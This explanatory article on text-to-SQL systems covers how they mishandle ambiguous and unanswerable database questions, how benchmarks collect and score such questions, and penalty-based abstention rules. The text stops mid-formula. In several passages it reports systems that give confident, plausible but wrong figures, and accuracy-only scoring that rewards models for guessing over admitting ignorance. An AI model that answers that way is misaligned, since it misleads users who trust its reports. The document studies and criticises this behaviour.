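# Recognizing unanswerable questions in AI analysis of enterprise databases

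## How a question in words becomes a number from a database

Most companies keep their sales, stock and accounts in databases. Until recently, an employee who wanted a figure from one had to write a query in SQL, the standard database query language, or find an analyst who could. Text-to-SQL systems translate a question in ordinary language into SQL, run the query and return the result. Large language models now do the translating well enough that Snowflake, Databricks and Microsoft all offer such assistants.

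Some questions, though, have no single answer in the data, or no answer at all. A question may have two reasonable readings, or it may need a column the database doesn't have. The system can usually write a query anyway, and the query will often run and return a number. A system can be good at writing SQL but bad at recognizing such questions, or the reverse.

### Tables, rows and queries

A relational database stores data in tables. Each column holds one kind of fact, such as an amount or a date, and each row holds one record. The schema lists the tables, their columns, and the links between tables.

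Take an invented company whose sales database has two tables. The `customers` table has one row per customer, with a number, a name and an industry. The `orders` table has one row per order, and its records start in January 2019. Four of its rows look like this:

| customer_id | region | amount | status | order_date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | North | 1200 | completed | 2019-01-14 |
| 17 | North | 3500 | completed | 2026-08-03 |
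| 42 | West | 900 | pending | 2026-09-21 |
| 5 | South | NULL | pending | 2026-09-22 |

NULL marks a missing value, which is different from zero. Here, someone entered the order before the two sides had agreed on a price. The SQL function SUM skips NULLs without warning, so this order adds nothing to a total. When there are no rows to add up, SUM returns NULL, while COUNT, which counts rows, returns 0.

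A query names the columns to return, the tables to take them from and the conditions that a row must meet. If the facts sit in two tables, the query also needs a join, which pairs up rows that share a value. The `orders` table holds only customer numbers, so revenue by industry takes a join:

```sql
SELECT customers.industry, SUM(orders.amount)
FROM orders
JOIN customers ON orders.customer_id = customers.customer_id
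GROUP BY customers.industry;
```

The last line produces one total per industry. A query that lists both tables and omits the matching condition is still valid SQL, but it pairs every order with every customer, so its totals are far too large.

### From the question to the reply

Suppose a manager asks how much completed orders in the North brought in during 2025. The system has to read this as a request for one sum under three conditions. Next comes schema linking, which matches the words of the question to the tables and columns: "brought in" to `amount`, "completed" to a value of `status`, "the North" to a value of `region`, and 2025 to a range of `order_date`. Then it writes the query:

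```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders
WHERE region = 'North' AND status = 'completed'
  AND order_date >= '2025-01-01' AND order_date < '2026-01-01';
```

When the database returns 5900000, the language model writes that completed orders in the North came to $5.9 million in 2025, and the manager often reads only that sentence.

Linking a question to the right tables and columns is easy when there are only two tables, but company databases can have thousands of columns, many of which hold codes. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `status=2` standing for a completed sale, which a list of columns does not reveal. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) sorted 500 of ChatGPT's errors and found that 41.6% came from linking the question to the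 wrong tables or columns. Another 40.8% came from mistakes about what the database contained, including tables that did not exist. Models have improved a great deal since, but *SQL Query Engine* (Ijaz, 2026) still lists invented table and column names among the most frequent errors of five open models.

Developers have responded by adding stages. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one stage narrows the schema to a few candidate columns, another writes several queries, another repairs those that fail, and a vote picks the winner. The system in *SIRIUS-SQL* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2026), built at Tencent, writes up to 32 candidate queries per question, runs them, and sorts the outcomes into clean results, errors, timeouts and empty results. It rewrites each type of failure differently, and if no candidate survives, it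 generates a fresh batch. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, instead trained a single model to do the whole job. Both designs aim to produce a query that runs.

### Three questions for the sales database

It is November 2026, and the manager types "revenue last quarter". A plausible query adds up everything dated July to September:

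```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders
WHERE order_date >= '2026-07-01' AND order_date < '2026-10-01';
```

The manager sees $4.8 million. If the query had included the condition `status = 'completed'`, the figure would have been $4.2 million, because $0.6 million of the quarter's orders are still pending. A sales team might well count pending orders, but an accountant might not. The question is ambiguous because it has two reasonable interpretations that give different answers. The manager can't tell from the reply "Revenue last quarter was $4.8 million" that the system chose between them.

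Next comes "profit margin by region". Margin is revenue minus cost, as a share of revenue, and no column in either table holds a cost. The question is unanswerable, since no query on this database can compute the figure. A first attempt might refer to a column named `cost`, and the database would reject it with an error. A second attempt might use only columns that exist:

```sql
SELECT region,
       100.0 * SUM(amount) / (SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders)
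         AS profit_margin
FROM orders GROUP BY region;
```

The query runs, and the manager sees North 34%, South 28%, East 22% and West 16% under the heading "profit margin". The numbers are actually each region's share of total revenue. They are plausible as margins, and the only clue on the screen is that they add up to 100%, which margins don't have to do.

The last request is "revenue in 2015". Every word of it fits the schema, and the obvious query is flawless:

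```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders
WHERE order_date >= '2015-01-01' AND order_date < '2016-01-01';
```

But the records start in 2019, so no row qualifies, SUM returns NULL, and the manager sees a blank. Many programmers and models wrap the sum in a function that turns NULL into 0, and then the reply becomes "Revenue in 2015 was $0". The company may have earned a lot that year, but its database has no information about it.

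### Why an error is safer than a number

The rejected query about `cost` does the least damage of these outcomes. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) points out that a failed query is safe for people who do not read the SQL, because the failure is visible. The danger is a query that runs and returns a believable number calculated on a different basis from the one the user had in mind. A manager will ask the finance department after learning that the database has no cost column, but may put a figure of 34% for the North on a slide.

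High average accuracy does not remove the problem. Wu (2026), who led the building of a system of this kind at Apple, gives the example in *Never the Number* of one that is right 85% of the time. Its wrong answers have the same format and confident wording as its right ones, so the user cannot tell them apart. An error message also leaves the user without the figure, and the user may give up on the tool, but at least the user knows that the figure is missing.

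Asking users to check the query may not catch this sort of mistake, since even people who write SQL themselves miss it. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) cites studies of students, one covering over 33,000 queries, in which learners routinely wrote legal queries with contradictory conditions or missing join conditions, and the database ran them without warning. Tools that explain a query help somewhat. In the user study behind *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), explanations and worked examples were more useful to non-experts than to experts, though they helped people find errors more than fix them. Participants at every skill level liked the chat-based correction tool least. One complained that it sometimes gave a wrong answer and no clues for checking the new query.

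The repair stage makes matters worse for unanswerable questions because it removes the visible failures. In Ijaz's system, an error such as a missing column goes back to the language model with the database's diagnostic hints, and the model writes a new query. The loop stops as soon as a query runs without error and returns at least one row. This works well for a misspelled column name, but the revenue-share query above also meets both conditions, so for the margin question the loop can replace a harmless error with a set of wrong percentages.

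Some systems also treat an empty result as a failure. Luo and colleagues take it as a sign that the query ran but missed the answer, often because a condition was too strict, and their system tries to recover. Ijaz's repair loop also counts an empty result as a failure. The 2015 query passes that check because it returns one row, which contains a NULL. But a query for 2015 revenue by region would have no groups and so return no rows, and the loop would start rewriting a correct query. On 75 test questions over three artificial databases, repair raised the best model's accuracy from 48.0% to 57.3%, but two of the five models ended up slightly worse than without it. Ijaz attributes this to the loop replacing correct queries that returned empty results with incorrect ones.

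### Spider, BIRD and execution accuracy

Researchers compare text-to-SQL systems mainly on two benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with reference answers. For *Spider* (2018), Yu, Zhang and colleagues had eleven students spend about 1,000 hours writing 10,181 questions, with matching SQL, over 200 databases. The test databases do not appear in the training data, so systems must handle unfamiliar schemas. BIRD, which Li and colleagues released in 2023, is closer to company data. It has 12,751 questions over 95 databases totaling 33.4 gigabytes, with messy values and short notes that explain codes and formulas. Two annotators independently wrote SQL for each question, and experts worked out an agreed answer when the two queries returned different results.

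The usual score is execution accuracy. For each question, the evaluator runs the system's query and the reference query on the same database and compares the results:

execution accuracy = (questions on which the two results are identical) / (all questions)

Progress by this measure has been fast. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 54.89% on BIRD, while a group of data engineers and database students scored 92.96%. Zhu and colleagues report that the top score on the BIRD leaderboard had reached 82% by August 2026. Zhu and Choi trained a single model that scored 93.0% on a subset of BIRD with corrected reference queries. This matches the human score, but the humans answered a different set of questions. Luo and colleagues reached 91.20% on Spider's test set.

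Two queries with different meanings can return the same result. The two revenue queries return the same total for a past quarter with no orders still pending, so execution accuracy cannot distinguish them. Yu and colleagues warned from the start that different queries can agree merely because both return NULL, as almost any sum over 2015 would in the sales database. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in *ParSEval* that some errors appear only when the data contain NULLs or duplicates, which a test database may lack. False matches are frequent enough to disturb training. Zhu and Choi measured an average false positive rate of 32.8% when they rewarded a model for matching results alone.

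The score can also be too low because reference queries contain mistakes. Zhu and Choi had experts review 2,500 of BIRD's training examples, and the experts corrected 61% of them. In an audit of Spider, BIRD and a smaller benchmark, Alrashed and colleagues traced over two thirds of a strong system's apparent failures to flawed labels.

Better labels would not fix a deeper limitation, which is that each question has only one reference answer. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit*, note that a request for a list of customers could properly return names, numbers or both, yet most scoring tools allow for only one reference query. Suppose "revenue last quarter" were a benchmark question and its reference counted completed orders only. A system that returned $4.8 million would score zero, as would one that asked the manager which figure was meant. A system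 that happened to pick the annotator's interpretation would get full marks. BIRD's home page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, describes one small official exception: since July 2023, the benchmark's maintainers have accepted two versions of an answer when several rows tie for first place. Xu and colleagues found that BIRD's questions still contain open choices.

The people who built the benchmarks tried to keep flawed questions out. Yu and colleagues told their annotators not to ask for "the most popular class" at a university, because popularity could mean ratings or enrolment. They acknowledged that real users ask such questions, but left clarification to later work because they wanted to test complex queries on unfamiliar databases. Zhu and Choi gave their experts a checklist requiring that each question be answerable from the database, have a single interpretation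 and yield a non-empty answer, and all three of the manager's questions would fail it.

When a reference query in BIRD returned NULL, Li and colleagues had experts adjust the conditions in the question until the query returned a proper result. An empty result on BIRD is therefore strong evidence that the query is wrong, and a repair stage that rewrites every query with an empty result is a sensible way to raise the score. An empty result is much weaker evidence in the sales database, because nobody has adjusted the manager's question about 2015 to make sure it has an answer.

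## Kinds of questions a database cannot settle, and how benchmarks collect them

Flawed questions were removed from Spider and BIRD, but other researchers have collected such questions and sorted them in different ways. *Did You Ask a Good Question?* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) introduced TriageSQL, the first benchmark of flawed questions to span many databases. *Know What I don't Know* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) sorted failed questions from a commercial text-to-SQL product. *PRACTIQ* (Dong, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) derived four ambiguous and four unanswerable categories from public datasets, while *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) concentrated on grammar and wording.

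The table merges their categories. None of these schemes has a separate category for contradictions or for periods the records do not cover, so the last two examples use the sales database.

| Kind | Example | Obstacle | Example from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous: column | "What is the maximum capacity of all stadiums?" | One column holds standing capacity, another seating capacity | Dong and colleagues |
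| Ambiguous: value | "Who is the Chemistry teacher?" | The school teaches Organic Chemistry and Physical Chemistry | Dong and colleagues |
| Ambiguous: filter | How many underage patients had an examination? | There is an age column but no agreed age limit | Dong and colleagues |
| Ambiguous: grammar | Show screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire contract | The contract may apply to both professions or only to editors | Saparina and Lapata |
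| Ambiguous: vague wording | "Who issued CD Special?" | The issuer could be the bank, the branch or both | Saparina and Lapata |
| Unanswerable: missing column | "Show me model name by sales" | The table lists brands, not models | Wang and colleagues |
| Unanswerable: missing value | "Count the total of Private hospitals" | No row has this category | Wang and colleagues |
| Unanswerable: missing join | Which student borrowed this library book? | Nothing links the library's tables to the students | Dong and colleagues |
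| Unanswerable: outside knowledge | Which team comes from a town known for tin mining? | The table names towns but does not describe them | Dong and colleagues |
| Unanswerable: beyond SQL | Draw a bar chart of word counts | SQL returns rows, not charts | Wang and colleagues |
| Unanswerable: missing records | "Revenue in 2015" | The records start in 2019 | Sales database |
| False premise: contradiction | "Which completed orders are still pending?" | Each order has only one status | Sales database |

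Grammar can also make the scope of a word such as "each" uncertain. "What activities does each gym offer?" may be a request for a separate list for every gym, or for only the activities that all the gyms offer.

A question with an ambiguous filter can look much like one that needs outside knowledge. The question about underage patients becomes answerable once the user names an age limit, because the database has an age column. The database has no column for what a town is known for, so the user would have to list the towns.

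Saparina and Lapata define ambiguity exactly. Two queries are non-equivalent if they return different results, apart from layout. For a question *s* on a given database, let *f(s)* be the set of non-equivalent queries that express its possible meanings. The question is ambiguous if the set has at least two members. Sarwar, Moghimifar and colleagues (2026), in *CLARITY*, a benchmark from Oracle, treat a question as unanswerable if no valid query exists. Together, the two definitions give a simple count:

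- |*f(s)*| = 0: unanswerable
- |*f(s)*| = 1: clear
- |*f(s)*| ≥ 2: ambiguous

The count depends on the rows as well as the wording, since the two revenue queries return the same result when no orders are pending. The count also fails for the 2015 question, which has only one sensible query but still gets a misleading answer. Saparina and Lapata's definition deliberately excludes such problems of coverage and missing values. The count misses contradictions in the same way. The question about completed orders that are still pending translates into one valid query that returns no rows, and the reply "none" is true but doesn't correct the manager's mistake. Such questions are closer to the subject of *PremiseSQL* (2026), a benchmark of premise critique and abstention.

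### Where the published schemes disagree

Zhang and colleagues count ambiguity as a type of unanswerable question, alongside small talk, missing information and requests that SQL cannot handle. Wang and colleagues, Dong and colleagues, and *QDA-SQL* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treat ambiguity as a separate category. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because Zhang and colleagues also want the system to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. It matters when an evaluator puts all these questions under one "unanswerable" label, because refusing to answer "revenue last quarter" then counts as correct, even though a single clarifying question would have led to the figure.

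Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025) argue in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* that ambiguity is not always a defect. Someone who asks for the average summer temperature in Copenhagen leaves the system to choose the months and years, and may accept any sensible choice. But if the request is only for "the average temperature", the place is missing and no convention supplies it. On this view, a system should answer the Copenhagen question and disclose its choices, but consult the user when the place is missing. The argument is most convincing when the choices barely affect the result. For "revenue last quarter", the choices change the result by $600,000, and the manager may not have known that they were leaving a choice to the system.

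A missing filter value is harder to classify. Sarwar and colleagues include a request to count the cards whose type code is "Prepaid", and their reference reply is a refusal because no card has that code. The obvious query would return 0, which may well be right. It would be wrong if the table omits prepaid cards or records them under another code, and the schema does not show whether it does. The choice between answering and refusing matters less for lookups. When a user asks for the New York Yankees' ground and the table of teams does not include them, an example from Dong and colleagues, the user learns much the same thing from an empty result as from a refusal.

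Human experts also find questions with a missing value difficult. When SQL experts sorted samples of PRACTIQ into its nine categories (eight kinds of flaw, plus answerable), they often marked these questions as answerable, mainly because they suspected that the value was in the database but not in the excerpt they saw.

Other categories describe the limits of a system rather than a gap in the data. Wang and colleagues class a question about China's balance of trade as unanswerable because their product lacked the formula, although the table has columns for exports and imports. A model that subtracts imports from exports can answer it. Zhang and colleagues include questions that need only uncommon SQL, which systems in 2020 could not write. A bar chart is impossible for a program that only returns rows but routine for one that can also write plotting code. These labels go out of date as systems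 improve, but even a better model cannot calculate a margin without a cost column.

### Collecting questions from users

Few studies have measured how often real users ask flawed questions. Wang and colleagues examined about 3,000 failed questions from users of their product, covering more than 30 tables from fields such as education and finance. Nearly 20% were ambiguous or unanswerable. Of these, 45% had an ambiguous column, 30% a missing column, 10% an ambiguous value, 7% a missing value and 6% an unknown formula, and 2% were out of scope. About 95% of the flawed questions were unintentional.

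The study classed about 20% of failed questions as flawed, which probably overstates how common flawed questions are, because the sample leaves out questions that were answered successfully. But the sample may also miss questions that got a plausible wrong number, because nobody noticed the failure. Wang and colleagues' own introduction gives the figure as 20% of user questions, omitting the word "failed". Saparina and Lapata cite the study as showing that ambiguity causes more than half of failures, but ambiguous questions were 55% of the flawed questions, or about 11% of the failures.

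A survey can collect questions without relying on the logs of one product. EHRSQL, a benchmark of questions about hospital records, surveyed hospital staff. People who write questions without seeing the schema will naturally ask for things the database lacks, so the unanswerable questions they write can reflect real needs. However, a survey cannot show how often each question would come up at work, and people may phrase a question more carefully for a researcher than for a search box.

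*TACO* (Deng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that people sent to a city data service in Beijing through websites, hotlines and service centers. The service combines data from 31 government departments. Most of the questions (87.63%) do not mention a database or table. For example, one user reports an auto repair shop that seems to have no license and asks for a check of emissions data in the area. Staff split complex requests into simpler ones, experts wrote the SQL by hand, and a separate team ran each query and verified the result. The final set contains 1,500 questions, each with a query that answers it correctly. Because this requirement excludes unanswerable questions, the set cannot show how common they are.

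TACO also uses "ambiguous" loosely. Its long, informal questions leave much unstated, but each has only one reference answer, as in BIRD.

Privacy restrictions prevent the use of closed models on the Beijing questions, so Deng and colleagues generated another 13,000 examples from Chinese and American open data. They extracted patterns from real queries, filled them with public tables and columns, and then had a language model write a question to match each query. Of 240 examples that people checked, 80.5% were correct, 14% needed a minor fix and 5.5% were wrong. One example in the paper relates school performance to public health by matching school districts in Washington state to community areas in Chicago. The SQL is valid, but any match between the two lists would be a coincidence.

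Most of the model scores in TACO come from 2024 models and are now dated. OpenAI's o1 answered 14.18% of the generated Beijing questions correctly when given the raw question and the full schemas. Rewriting the question to make its intent explicit raised this to 18.58%, and retrieving the relevant tables as well raised it to 32.74%. Finding the right tables among some 3,000 was evidently a bigger obstacle than unclear wording.

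### Deleting and duplicating columns

Changing the database behind a clean question takes less work. Wang and colleagues start from questions such as "What is the score where record is 0–2?" If they delete the `Score` column, the question becomes unanswerable. If they replace it with `Our Score` and `Opponent Score`, the question becomes ambiguous. They made about 23,000 such examples from two collections of questions about single tables. Three annotators checked the added columns in the development and test sets and rejected about 5% of the candidates. The two edits reproduce only the kinds of flaws that made up 75% of the flawed questions in their product study.

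AmbiQT, the benchmark in *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (2023), applies the idea to Spider's larger databases. Its makers had ChatGPT write two synonyms for each column. They also created overlapping tables and, as *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) describes, added precomputed totals, so that every question has two valid queries. Saparina and Lapata count 23,295 ambiguous questions in AmbiQT but object that its databases are unrealistic. Few designers would keep a "Scriptwriters" table next to an identical "Screenwriters" table. A question about such a pair is also not ambiguous by Saparina and Lapata's definition, because both queries return the same rows.

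Deleting a column does not always make a question unanswerable. If a table loses its age column but keeps dates of birth, a query can still calculate the ages, and an evaluator who trusts the "unanswerable" label will mark a correct answer wrong. To guard against this, Dong and colleagues use a language model to check, after each edit, whether the question belongs in the intended category.

For TriageSQL, Zhang and colleagues gathered 390,000 questions from about 20 existing datasets. They took small talk from collections of chat and web questions, and most of the requests that SQL cannot handle from datasets of statements about tables. To create questions with missing information, they deleted one to three columns that the reference query used. They created some of the ambiguous questions by shortening a phrase, for example changing "away team" to "team" where the table also has a home team.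 Two students with SQL expertise picked 500 test examples of each type, and two others confirmed them.

In 2020, the language model RoBERTa reached an average F1 score of 60% on this test set. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's labels that are right, with recall, the share of true cases it finds. For ambiguous questions, F1 was only 17%, because the model found just 9% of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ambiguity is inherently difficult, but the model may also have had too few examples to learn from. The training data contained fewer than 1,000 ambiguous questions, compared with up to 10,000 of each of the other types.

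### Writing the database around the ambiguity

Saparina and Lapata avoided damaged databases by starting with the ambiguity. They chose 16 domains, such as banking and health, and had a language model propose facts that would support a given ambiguity, for instance several gyms that all offer yoga. They discarded more than half of its 1,883 proposals, and the model then wrote databases around the rest. Crowd workers with SQL experience wrote the ambiguous questions and a clear version of each interpretation. Their benchmark, AMBROSIA, has 846 databases and 1,277 ambiguous questions. The ambiguity comes from scope in 501 questions, from the attachment of a phrase in 362 and from vague wording in 414. The queries for each question's different interpretations return different, non-empty results.

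The models of 2024 did badly, even when they were told that questions might be ambiguous and instructed to write a query for each interpretation. Llama 3 70B, the best of them, produced 31% of the reference queries for ambiguous questions, compared with 65% for clear ones. It found every interpretation for only 1.9% of the ambiguous questions. Among the attachment questions for which it got at least one query right, 98% of its correct interpretations applied the phrase to both groups, for example by taking both the screenwriters and the editors to be on work-for-hire contracts. A user who meant the phrase to apply only to the editors would almost always have received the wrong list.

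AMBROSIA's databases average three to five rows per table and have simple column names. *ARCS* (2026) objects that questions in benchmarks of this kind have at most one point of ambiguity, with two or three interpretations, and come from a few templates. AMBROSIA also has no unanswerable questions, but *To RAG or Not to RAG, That Is the Question* adds 2,535 in an extension called Ambrosia+.

### Generating whole conversations

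Dong and colleagues edit Spider's databases and then construct each conversation backward from its final query. In the stadium example, a language model replaces the column `Capacity` with two columns, for standing and seating capacity. A program swaps one of the new columns into the original SQL to produce the final query. The language model then writes a user clarification that leads to this query. Dong and colleagues run every query and discard any conversation whose query fails.

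PRACTIQ has about 1,800 flawed questions, plus 1,034 that Dong and colleagues took unchanged from Spider and treated as answerable. Experts who checked 20 examples of each kind of flaw agreed with the label 93.75% of the time, though only 80% for ambiguous values. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted 74.3% of questions into the right category after seeing three worked examples of each category. Once the flawed questions were clarified, the same model wrote correct queries for 71% of them, compared with 79% of the answerable ones.

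Sun and colleagues had Gemini Pro write entire dialogues, with a randomly assigned question type at each turn. They produced 10,874 dialogues and kept an unanswerable example only if the model confirmed its label five times in a row.

To build CLARITY, Sarwar and colleagues reword the question and leave the database unchanged. Their program picks one or two columns or values from the reference query. GPT-5 then invents a term that fits several entries in the database, or none, and works it into the question. Other models check the term and the question, and all must approve. In the conversations that follow, the simulated user may reply briefly, at length, with a partial answer or with "I don't know". CLARITY has 9,879 single questions and 19,269 conversations, derived from Spider and BIRD. Three experts checked a sample and found every label correct for most kinds of question, but only 81.2%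 correct for ambiguous values in BIRD.

Given no examples, GPT-5 wrote the complete set of valid queries for 15.0% of questions with one ambiguous column and 5.2% of those with two. Sarwar and colleagues also tested AmbiSQL, a system that detects ambiguities and asks the user about them. It flagged 99.6% of the Spider questions with one ambiguous column, but identified the right term and columns in only 57.8%. With two ambiguous columns, it flagged every question but identified the right terms and columns in only 20.4%. These detection rates were measured only on ambiguous questions, so a system that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The identification rates are more informative, because a clarifying question about the wrong column does not help the user.

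### Can a detector learn the editing instead of the flaw?

If edited examples have something in common besides the flaw, a detector trained on them can learn to recognize that instead. Zhang and colleagues anticipated that a database with deleted columns may simply look incomplete, so they also took some answerable examples and deleted columns that the question did not need. Their model's F1 for questions with missing information was 74% without these decoys and 49% with them. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from detecting that columns had been deleted.

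A model can also identify unanswerable questions by recognizing the dataset they came from. Zhang and colleagues' model reached an F1 of 92% on requests beyond SQL and 83% on small talk, both of which came from different datasets than the answerable questions. It reached 54% on missing information, where many of the questions came from the same datasets as the answerable ones. Small talk is easy to recognize whatever its source, so these scores don't show whether the model recognized the kind of question or the dataset it came from.

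Rewording questions is more likely to leave traces in the text. *Learning to Clarify* (2024) describes AmbigSQL, which pairs a clear and an ambiguous request for the same schema and query, so the two can differ only in wording. The reworded BIRD questions in CLARITY average 17.47 tokens (words or parts of words), against 14.93 in the originals, and the frequency of comparative expressions rises from 7.2% to 19.9%. Some are plainly artificial, such as a request for lesson time "where appellation is Janessa and identity component is Sawayn", which hardly anyone would type to look up a name. Sarwar and colleagues regard the shift in language as a deliberate enrichment, but a detector could exploit it.

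Hiding the schema from a detector would directly test whether it relies on the style of the questions. The question alone doesn't show whether a column is missing, so a detector that still beat chance would have to be using style. Benchmarks that edit only the database should pass this test fairly easily if the same questions also appear with the original database. Stylistic traces matter less for a general-purpose model that has never trained on the benchmark, although even a few examples can reveal patterns in how the questions were generated. With a handful of CLARITY examples in the prompt, GPT-5's score for complete sets of queries rose from 15.0% to 50.3% on questions with one ambiguous column. Some of that gain may have come from the examples showing the model what output was expected.

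### How far constructed mistakes resemble real ones

Dong and colleagues defend editing the database, arguing that real users often do not know what it contains. But the questions that result are not worded the way such users would word them. The people who wrote Spider's questions could see the tables, and *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* points out that column names usually appear word for word in the questions. After a column is deleted, such a question still contains its exact name, so simply comparing the question's words with the remaining column names can reveal that it is missing. A manager who asks what the North "brought in" gives no such clue. Gomm and colleagues examined 15 collections of questions about tables and found that many were full of references that only someone who had seen the data could make.

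They also found that only a small fraction of the questions in these collections were unambiguous. Their standard is strict because it assumes the user has no particular database in mind, and knowing the database would settle some of the ambiguity. Even so, the "answerable" half of an edited benchmark probably contains questions with several interpretations. If a detector flags one of these questions, it is scored as a false alarm.

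Deng and colleagues directly compare real and generated questions, which is rare. Three open models scored between 5.33% and 8.47% on the real Beijing questions and between 6.52% and 9.96% on the generated ones. The generated questions were slightly easier for every model, but the scores were close, which is encouraging for generated questions in general. The comparison provides little evidence about generated flaws, because every question in both sets has a correct query and the generated queries partly follow patterns from the real ones.

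The mix of questions is also artificial. Flawed questions make up 80% of TriageSQL's test set and about 64% of PRACTIQ. Wang and colleagues found a much smaller share, one fifth, even among failures. Suppose a detector catches 90% of flawed questions and wrongly flags 10% of clear ones. On PRACTIQ's mix, about 94% of its alarms would be right. If one question in ten were flawed, it would raise nine correct alarms and nine false ones per hundred questions, so half of its alarms would interrupt users needlessly.

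## Scoring answers, clarifying questions and refusals

A detector that raises one false alarm for every correct one may still be worth having, depending on how much harm a wrong number does compared with a needless interruption. Execution accuracy doesn't measure either harm.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that guessing earns a higher average score than abstaining on any test that gives one point for a correct answer and none for an error or an "I don't know". For example, submitting a query with only a 10% chance of matching the reference earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing.

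Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations, meaning plausible false statements, begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen them will get them wrong if it answers. Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know. But developers compare models on benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

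OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model is slightly more accurate, but if each correct answer added one point and each error subtracted one, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4.

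The proof concerns the scoring rule and cannot show how much benchmark scores influence developers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment that illustrates how those scores could discourage abstention. Four leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers were inconsistent. Errors fell for all four models, but so did accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected this safeguard.

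The incentive is even stronger on Spider and BIRD, because both were designed to exclude questions that deserve a refusal. Teaching a system to notice a missing cost column earns no points on either benchmark, and the system loses points whenever it refuses by mistake.

### TrustSQL's penalty score

Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, added unanswerable questions, which they call infeasible, and a penalty *c* for wrong answers:

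| Question | Correct query | Wrong query | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | +1 | −*c* | 0 |
| Unanswerable | impossible | −*c* | +1 |

The final score is the average over all questions, as a percentage. Abstaining on an answerable question scores zero because Lee, Chay and colleagues regard it as neither useful nor harmful. They report results for three values of the penalty *c*. At *c* = 0, errors are not penalized. At *c* = 10, one error cancels out ten correct responses. In the strictest setting, *c* equals *N*, the number of test questions, so a single error outweighs all the correct responses.

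The best action follows from two probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that the query is correct and *u* the chance that the question is unanswerable. The expected scores are:

- answer: *p* − *c*(1 − *p*)
- abstain: *u*

Answering is better when *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > *u*, which rearranges to

*p* > (*u* + *c*) / (1 + *c*)

With *c* = 4 and *u* = 0.1, the threshold is 4.1 / 5 = 0.82. A query with an 85% chance of being correct scores an average of 0.85 − 4 × 0.15 = 0.25, more than the 0.1 for abstaining. At 80%, the average score is 0, so the system should abstain.

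A query can be correct only if the question is answerable, so *p* is at most 1 − *u*. Answering is therefore never the better choice once *u* exceeds 1/(*c* + 2), which is one in six at *c* = 4 and one in twelve at *c* = 10. When the penalty is high, even a modest suspicion that the data are missing justifies a refusal, however good the system is at writing SQL.

*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold for questions about hospital records but uses the simpler *c*/(1 + *c*), which leaves out *u*. Using the exact threshold changed none of the scores by more than 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 3% of the questions were unanswerable, and a separate check for those ran first.

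### Chow's reject option

The threshold is a version of an older rule, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. A classifier assigns each input to a class, such as a letter of the alphabet, and a reject option lets it decline. If the penalty is 1 for an error and *d* for a rejection, the classifier should reject any input whose most probable class has a probability below 1 − *d*. With *d* = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the classifier only has to determine whether the probability is above or below the threshold, not its exact value.

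Subtracting each penalty score from 1 and dividing by 1 + *c* converts it to a cost in Chow's rule. The cost is then 0 for a correct query, 1 for a wrong one, and (1 − *u*)/(1 + *c*) on average for abstaining. One minus the cost of abstaining is (*u* + *c*)/(1 + *c*), the threshold derived above. This cost varies from question to question because *u* does, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule in a form that allows such variation.

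Research on the reject option usually assumes that each input has a correct class, even if the classifier can't find it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs that could belong to several classes, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. "Revenue in 2015" fits neither description well, because its wording is clear and familiar and only the records are missing.

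Chow's rule also assumes that the probabilities are accurate. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work that found the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. Song and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate whether each answer was correct. For one model, the classifier gave 44% of the answers a raw score of at least 0.9, but only 71% of those were correct. At *c* = 4, delivering them would lose an average of 0.45 points each. Song and colleagues therefore adjusted the scores to match observed accuracy before applying the threshold.

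### When a clarifying question is worth its cost

TrustSQL leaves out ambiguous questions because resolving them takes a conversation. Extending the rule to cover them requires a cost *k* for the user's time and patience, in the same points as the score. Let *V* be the expected score of the best action after the user has replied. Asking is the best choice when

*V* − *k* > max(*p* − *c*(1 − *p*), *u*)

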